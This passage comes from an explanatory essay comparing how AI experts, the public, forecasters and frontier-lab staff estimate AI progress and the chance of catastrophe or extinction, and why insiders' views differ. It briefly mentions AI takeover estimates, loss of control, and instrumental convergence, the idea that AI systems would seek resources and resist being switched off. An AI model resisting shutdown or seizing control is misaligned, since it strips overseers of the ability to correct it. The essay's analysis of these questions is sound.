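| Public | 2037 | 3 hours | 7.25 |

The public expected AI to reach the eight-hour mark seven years later than the experts did, and expected AI to matter less. All three groups' forecasts were probably too cautious. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In November 2026, METR, which runs this benchmark, reported that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% figure kept to that pace, it passed eight hours in the autumn of 2026.

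Many Americans seem to expect AI to become more autonomous but less useful than experts do. In Pew's survey, 40% of the public thought it very likely that AI would think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought it unlikely. Only 17% of the public thought it very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 74% of experts.

AI researchers and the public hardly differ on how likely AI is to have subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% that such an AI would exist by 2034, while the American public gave 30%. Both groups also guessed how each group would answer, and their guesses were too high for both. Researchers typically guessed that their colleagues would say 50%, twice the actual median. People may similarly overestimate how firmly others, including insiders, believe the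 more dramatic predictions about AI.

### The chance of catastrophe

Pew's experts were less worried than the public about serious harm. Pew found that 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years, while 18% of the public and 46% of experts thought it unlikely. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as major harm.

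*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) is the largest survey to ask researchers about extinction, though it is now three years old. It was conducted in autumn 2023 and covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kestin and Soares, who adapted this question for their Harvard audience, note that a minority who gave very high estimates pulled the average up to 16.2%. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

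About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

These answers can be set beside two others, from the American public in 2023 and from leaders of the AI safety community in 2026.

| Group | Date | What they estimated | Median | Average |
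|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | June 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% | 16% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The researchers' median was a third of the public's, although the question put to researchers covered more outcomes and had no deadline. Many people in the public survey probably made up their numbers on the spot, but AI researchers in general still do not fit the common picture of frightened scientists and an oblivious public.

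Critics have disputed the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to its framing and to links between AI Impacts, which ran it, and effective altruism. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers tried to avoid attracting only worried people by not revealing the topic in the invitation and by paying respondents. They also asked similar questions in several ways. These precautions help with who answered, but not with the effect of mentioning extinction in the questions. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an article on a little-known website, describes a University College London survey that let researchers name their own concerns. Very few mentioned the end of the world. Similarly, the British public named AI as a cause of extinction less often when they had no list to choose from. A researcher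 can sincerely put the risk at 5% and still be more concerned about something else.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The main expert study since then, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers much smaller disasters. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated those within their own expertise. For 18 of the risks, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities.

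A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so an event could meet this definition and still fall far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues mention a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. An expert could accept both figures without contradiction.

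### Researchers, lab staff and the safety community

The AI safety leaders in the table were 59 people who answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their estimates of the danger ranged from 5% to 95%. Their median date for an AI able to automate over 90% of jobs, including physical ones, was 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts considered an easier milestone, an AI that could outdo most professionals at desk work alone. Their median date was 2050, 17 years later, even assuming such an AI arrives this century.

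Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a similar contrast. Half of the forecasters surveyed expected machines that beat humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Most were early in their AI careers and held views typical of the safety community. The researchers in the 2023 survey, asked about the same kind of machine, gave even odds of it arriving by 2047.

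Much less is known about the staff of frontier labs, because no published survey seems to have sampled them at random. The closest evidence is a set of interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger held in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, including seven who worked at frontier labs, four who had left one, and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating it, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

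Field and colleagues found some participants through a training programme for AI safety researchers, which may have made the group more worried than average. Their interviews are better evidence of how lab staff think than of how common those views are. Over a thousand employees signed the July 2026 letter warning about losing control of AI, but signing didn't require them to say how likely they thought that was.

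### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

Journalists often quote individuals instead of surveys. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of AI risk from below 0.01% (AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Such a list shows how widely experts disagree, but its average isn't meaningful because people are included for having well-known opinions.

The numbers also refer to different outcomes. The list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. In a 2023 blog post, he gave that figure as the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, which covers more than extinction. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

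Many p(doom) estimates depend on an unstated condition. In September 2026, Axios quoted Christiano as expecting a permanent loss of control if people built superintelligence without better alignment. Someone who thinks that outcome is 80% likely under that condition, but sees only a 25% chance that anyone will build superintelligence that way, should give an overall figure of 20%. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore report different p(doom)s, because one gives the 80% and the other the 20%. A single number also doesn't show whether someone is pessimistic about AI or about governments.

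### Ten per cent, inside a lab and outside

When Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction at over 10%, people outside the industry understood him differently than his colleagues did. Axios explains that inside a lab, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. To people outside, it sounds like a failure rate, and almost nobody would accept a 10% failure rate in a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

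A 10% estimate of the chance of extinction can come from uncertainty about whether the arguments for it are right. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one in five chance that the main arguments about misaligned superintelligence are right. The researcher puts the probability of extinction at 50% if they are right and close to zero if they are wrong. The overall estimate is then 0.2 × 50%, or 10%. Better evidence would push it towards 50% or towards zero, so the estimate doesn't mean the researcher believes the true danger is moderate.

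An aircraft's failure rate, by contrast, comes from records of many flights, so in this respect the comparison with a plane is misleading.

The public's reaction is a sensible guide to what to do, though. A passenger who learns that engineers disagree about whether a wing is sound, and on balance put the chance of a crash at 10%, has as much reason to stay on the ground as one who learns of a known 10% failure rate. The engineers' uncertainty is also a reason to wait, because more tests might resolve it. Saeri and colleagues use a much milder definition of catastrophe, but they point out that many risk management frameworks would still treat a 10% chance of it over five years as intolerable.

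Some insiders accept this and carry on because they believe a rival would build the technology anyway, so leaving the company wouldn't remove the risk. Passengers have no similar reason to board a plane, which may be why the argument persuades so few people outside the industry.

### Do insiders know something that others don't?

Lab staff have new models weeks before the public and early data on future ones months ahead. Axios describes an "AI twilight zone" by contrasting a mid-career manager, who uses AI for searches and emails and can't see what the fuss is about, with an Anthropic employee who watches it improve all day. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, wrote on X in January 2026 that he had never seen "such a yawning inside/outside gap". He said people in San Francisco were putting swarms of AI agents in charge of their lives and consulting chatbots before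 every decision. He was describing how people used AI, not how much they feared it.

Access and heavy use probably explain some of the disagreement about how fast AI will progress. One current or former insider told Field and colleagues that lab staff remember what models could do two years ago and which arguments against further progress turned out to be wrong. But people can expect rapid progress without access. Superforecasters, most of whom can't see inside the labs, expected the eight-hour mark two years earlier than the AI experts did.

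Access explains fear much less well. A lead of weeks or months can't account for a disagreement that has lasted over 20 years, or for the alarm of people like Yoshua Bengio who work at universities. If close contact with AI were enough to frighten people, Pew's experts would have been more worried than the public about major harm, but they weren't.

### Selection, friends and money

Selection explains more of the difference. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. People who think superintelligence is impossible have little reason to spend their careers making it safe, so a survey of safety researchers will show more concern than a survey of the whole field. Selection probably also makes AI researchers as a group more hopeful than the public, since few people choose a career in a technology they expect to do harm.

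Intelligibberish notes that only 21% of the experts in one survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. This lack of knowledge may help explain why the least informed experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* were also the least worried. But sceptics may have seen no reason to read the arguments, and it is hard to separate the two explanations.

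Believers also spend a lot of time together. An essay in American Affairs describes San Francisco's AI world as smaller than most outsiders would expect, and Axios imagines a typical AI employee spending nights and weekends with fellow enthusiasts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A critic objected to the poll at the 2026 summit on these grounds, arguing that the organisers had invited like-minded people and given them memos to read beforehand. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

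Social pressure works in the opposite direction at universities. One researcher told Field and colleagues that an academic who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another said academics use criticism to prove that they know enough. If agreement among lab staff is weak evidence because they influence each other, the same is true of agreement among sceptical professors.

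Insiders' financial interests fit some of their beliefs better than others. Employees with shares in a lab gain if investors think AI will soon be very powerful, and some of the academics interviewed said that labs had an incentive to exaggerate. The writer Jasmine Sun said on the podcast of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours that the AI community itself spreads the belief that anyone without equity in frontier AI will have no economic leverage in future. So the belief may lead people to seek shares, as well as result from holding them.

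Pew's data allow a rough test of whether experts' views depend on where they work. Among experts at private companies, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, only slightly more than the 55% at universities. But 39% of those at companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 60% at universities. Where experts work seems to affect their trust in the industry much more than their hopes for the technology. Financial interest explains their fears least well, since most companies with a dangerous product prefer to call it safe, although some critics see AI companies' warnings as marketing.

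### How closeness can mislead

Sceptics reply that insiders can be wrong because they are so close to the technology. Abram Brown of The Information wrote in March 2026 that even the smartest people in technology tend to be "stubbornly blind" to life outside their own world. He cited Meta's continued support for its deserted virtual-reality world and the $69.3 million that two enthusiasts paid for a piece of digital art in 2021.

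Those were mistakes about what customers wanted, which nobody can see from inside a company. Insiders are in a better position to judge what a model can do, and outside tests have largely confirmed that AI is improving fast. So Brown's criticism applies better to predictions about how quickly ordinary people will adopt AI, or how society will respond to it, than to predictions about the models.

The record of AI forecasting gives sceptics a stronger argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a historical tendency for forecasters to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 was 24 years away, which fits this pattern. The safety leaders' date of 2033 is too soon to fit it, and will be much easier to check.

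The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in autumn 2026 may provide a better test of the explanations. If people who see unreleased models but own no shares become as alarmed as the staff, it will seem more likely that the alarm comes from seeing the models and less likely that it comes from having money at stake. The test won't rule out the possibility that the work attracts people who are already worried, because many evaluators come from the safety community and were worried before they arrived.
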